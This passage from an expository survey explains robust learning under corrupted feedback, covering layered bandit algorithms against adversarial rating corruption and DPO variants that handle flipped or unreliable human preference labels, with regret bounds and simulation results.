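2. In each round, pick layer 1 with probability 1/2, layer 2 with probability 1/4, layer 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
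3. Show the remaining option that this layer has tried least, and record the rating in this layer only.
4. If the layer's averages differ by more than the sum of their margins, drop the worse option from this layer and from every faster one.
5. If the chosen layer has no options left, show one that remains in the fastest layer that still has any.

All layers use the same margin, √(L/n) + L/n with L = ln(4KT·log T/δ), which doesn't contain C. Slow layers tolerate more corruption only because the algorithm uses them less often. If C is at most 2^ℓ, layer ℓ receives at most one unit of corruption on average, and the term L/n allows for the chance that it receives more.

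On the website, L is about 24. To make layer 1 drop A, the adversary must control the ratings for about the first 730 rounds. Layer 2 receives only a quarter of those rounds, too few to drop anything. Once the attack stops, layer 2 collects honest ratings and drops B after about 31,000 rounds, which also removes B from layer 1. Layer 1 is now empty, so the website shows A. The loss over 10 million visitors is about 10,000 helpful ratings instead of two million. To make each further layer drop A, the adversary would have to control twice as many rounds.

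With probability at least 1−δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T] · log(KT/δ) / Δ,

where the sum runs over the inferior options and Δ is an option's gap to the best one. The term with C reflects a delay. The first layer that tolerates the corruption gets only about one round in C, and until it drops a bad option, faster layers may keep showing it. On clean feedback, the bound is larger than the usual one by a factor of about log T. With the published margins, the website would lose about 6,800 helpful ratings on clean feedback, compared with 410 if it knew that C was zero.

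A method that does well on clean feedback cannot avoid regret proportional to C. Lykouris and colleagues prove that if a method's expected regret on clean feedback is of order log(T)/Δ, then for some corruption budgets C an adversary can force regret of order C. This holds even if the learner knows that the corruption is either zero or C.

The layers resemble the grid in Lepski-type selection, where more cautious levels can also overrule less cautious ones. But Lepski-type selection uses the same data at every level, whereas here each rating belongs to a single layer. Random assignment prevents the adversary from concentrating corrupted ratings in a slow layer's first few observations, but it doesn't reduce their overall share. If a constant share of all ratings is false, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret bound.

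### What later work found

*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extended the layered method to a continuous range of options. Other work examined how much the result depends on the adversary not seeing the learner's choice.

An adversary who does see it can save the budget for the rare rounds in which the learner retries an option it has mostly abandoned. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a 2022 result by He and colleagues for linear bandits, where rewards depend linearly on d features. Suppose a method isn't told C, and its expected regret on clean feedback is at most R, which grows more slowly than T. Corruption of order R/d can then force the method's regret to grow in proportion to T. He and colleagues' own method needs an assumed budget, such as √T. According to *Mixing Makes Markovian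 Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), the method's guarantee becomes useless once C exceeds the assumed budget. For 10 million rounds, √T is about 3,200, or 0.03% of the rounds.

Even against the weaker adversary, not knowing C can provably increase regret. Castiglioni and Stradi (2026), in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*, study a seller who posts a price in each round and sees only whether the buyer accepts. The buyer's valuation depends linearly on d features, and up to C of the responses may be false. When C is known, their method has regret of order Cd + d² log T. When C is unknown, a randomised version adds a term of order d log² T. They prove that no method with a guarantee that holds with probability 1−1/T can replace log² T with a smaller order while keeping the rest of the regret proportional to C.

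The proof compares a product that buyers value at 0.5 with one that they value at 1. Only prices above 0.5 can distinguish the two cases, and each test of such a price loses a sale if the value is 0.5. Suppose a seller makes far fewer than log² T of these tests on clean feedback. If we divide the rounds into about log T periods, each several times as long as all earlier periods combined, at least one period contains far fewer than log T tests.

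Now let the true value be 1. The adversary falsifies all s responses before that period and another s at random within it. With a probability above 1/T, the random falsifications include every test. The seller then gets the same responses it would get at a value of 0.5, and charges too little for the whole period. The lost revenue exceeds what the guarantee allows, so the seller needs about log T tests in each of log T periods.

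### Preference labels with a common flip rate

Developers often train language models on human preferences. A rater compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the marked response and lowers that of the other, relative to a reference copy of the model. Let m be the margin, a scaled measure of how strongly the model now favours the marked response. DPO treats 1/(1+e^(−m)) as the probability that a rater would mark this response, and minimises the loss ℓ(m) = ln(1+e^(−m)).

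In the simplest model of label errors, each label is reversed with the same probability ε, called the flip rate. Most work on learning from wrong labels uses a fixed set of labels, so it is closer to ordinary robust estimation than to bandits.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for flips by replacing the loss with

[(1−β)ℓ(m) − βℓ(−m)] / (1−2β),

where β is the assumed flip rate. If β equals ε, the terms for the reversed order cancel on average, leaving the loss for clean labels. With n comparisons and d parameters, they prove an error of order √(d/n)/(1−2ε) for a simplified class of models. Unlike under Huber's model, the error shrinks to zero even if ε stays fixed, because the form of the contamination is known. But the theory requires the flip rate, which Chowdhury and colleagues choose by cross-validation in practice.

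If the assumed flip rate β is below the true rate ε, the loss behaves as if a share (ε−β)/(1−2β) of the labels were still flipped. If β is too high, the corrected loss may have no minimum. With β = 0.10 and clean labels, this happens for every pair on which more than 90% of raters would agree, and training then pushes the margin up without limit. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports a relative error of 0.445 for robust DPO and 0.162 for ordinary DPO in simulations without flips.

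A learner that only has to identify the better response, not how strongly raters prefer it, does not need to know the flip rate ε. As long as ε is below one half, the response that most raters prefer also gets most of the labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses losses for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is constant. With these losses, flips multiply every difference in average loss between models by 1−2ε, so the best model stays the same.

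The strength of a preference does depend on ε. If 70% of labels favour a response, 70% of raters may prefer it and never make mistakes, or all of them may prefer it and flip 30% of their labels. Here the data can provide an upper bound on the contamination, the reverse of Huber's model. If 95% of the labels for one pair agree, a flip rate shared by all pairs can't exceed about 5%. This bound requires many labels per pair, and it fails if flips are more common on other pairs.

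Real flip rates are hard to measure. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model's predictions differed from 25% of the human labels it was trained on in a dialogue data set and 20% in a summarisation data set. These differences include the reward model's mistakes and pairs on which reasonable people disagree.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) doesn't require a flip rate but introduces another tuning constant, whose best value may also have to be found by search.

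### Raters with different error rates

Some raters are more careful than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study the general statistical problem in which each observation has its own probability of being corrupted. For the mean of bounded data, the best squared error is of the order of the smallest value of

1/N(t) + t²

over all thresholds t, where N(t) is the number of observations with a corruption rate of at most t. Suppose 1,000 observations have a rate of 1% and 100,000 have a rate of 20%. Using only the first group gives 0.0011, while using everything gives 0.04, so it is better to discard 99% of the data.

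Chaudhuri and colleagues assume the learner knows the rates, although upper bounds within a constant factor are enough. Their advice to discard data also doesn't apply to random flips, because a rater who flips 20% of labels still provides useful information, and one who flips 80% is just as useful once the learner reverses the labels.

Two recent methods estimate each rater's reliability during training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, alternate between two steps. First, they compute the probability that each label is correct. If the rater's current reliability is η and the model gives the marked preference a probability p, this is

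pη / [pη + (1−p)(1−η)].

If a rater has reliability η = 0.9 and the model considers one of their labels only 5% likely, that label has a 32% chance of being correct. It then counts with weight 0.32 as marked and 0.68 as reversed. The next step updates the model and sets each rater's reliability to the average of these probabilities over that rater's labels.

On a data set with 227 human raters, this method raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on a standard benchmark from 39.3% with ordinary DPO to 44.4%. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones, but only if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences.

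*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) considers simulated robots that learn from preferences while they act, so an error in the learned reward changes which behaviour the raters see next. Each rater has a trust value, and the method reverses the rater's labels when that value is negative. Reversing the learned reward and every trust value at once leaves all the label probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone can't determine which version is right.

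Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with a learned reward of zero and equal trust in every rater, which lets the majority decide. In simulations with ten raters, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. When adversarial raters were in the majority, it learned the opposite of the intended reward. Equal trust alone is not enough, because when the learned reward started from large random values, the method found the correct direction only about 57% of the time, even when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones.

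Both methods assume that there is one correct preference. A rater with unusual but sincere values looks like an unreliable or adversarial one, so either method may discount or reverse that rater's labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a single reliability value can't describe a rater who is an expert on some subjects and not on others.

### Finding individual flipped labels

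Other methods assess each comparison separately. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the flip probability from features such as the length of the responses. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's own margins to treat each label as partly correct, partly flipped and partly a tie. RW-DPO, by Luo and colleagues, gives each comparison a weight between 0 (reversed) and 1 (fully trusted). A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label.

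Luo and colleagues compared several methods on a small language model with 19,852 comparisons, flipping some of the labels at random. The table shows win rates against DPO trained without added flips, so 50% means equally good:

| Method | Needs the flip rate? | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Robust DPO | Yes (given the true rate) | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
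| PLC-DPO | No | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | No | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The two newer methods did better than robust DPO, even though robust DPO was given the true flip rate. Finding the flipped labels probably explains only part of their advantage. Both methods also beat DPO on data with no added flips. When measured on the final model, PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than random corrections would, yet it performed as well as RW-DPO. RW-DPO was more selective, but caught only about 30% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the other labels. Both methods also have their own tuning constants.

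A single label gives limited evidence of whether it was flipped. Suppose the learner knows that 90% of raters prefer the first response and that a label has a 50% chance of being flipped. Luo and colleagues' formula then implies that any rule for deciding whether the label was flipped has at least a 10% chance of being wrong, because a genuine minority vote looks the same as a flipped majority vote. Identifying every flip among 20,000 comparisons would require roughly 99.995% of raters to agree on each comparison.

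### Which statistical results carry over

Random flips are a special case of Huber's model in which Q is the distribution of reversed labels. Guarantees that hold for every Q, such as those for the tournament of pairwise tests, therefore apply to flipped labels if the comparisons are independent and the preference model is correct. Impossibility results don't automatically apply, because their proofs use a Q that random flips may not be able to produce.

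In bandit problems the observations are not independent, because earlier results determine what the learner tries next. Lykouris and colleagues therefore needed a separate proof for their layers. The argument that the same data can have two explanations still applies, and Castiglioni and Stradi's lower bound uses it.

For large language models, the connection is mostly an analogy. Lepski-type selection needs a known bound on the error at each assumed contamination level, and these methods provide no such bound for a trained language model. Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can recover the direction of the preferences when a fixed share of labels is flipped, but only in a linear model whose preferences become increasingly clear-cut as the amount of data grows. The theorem does not cover the settings they used for the language model.
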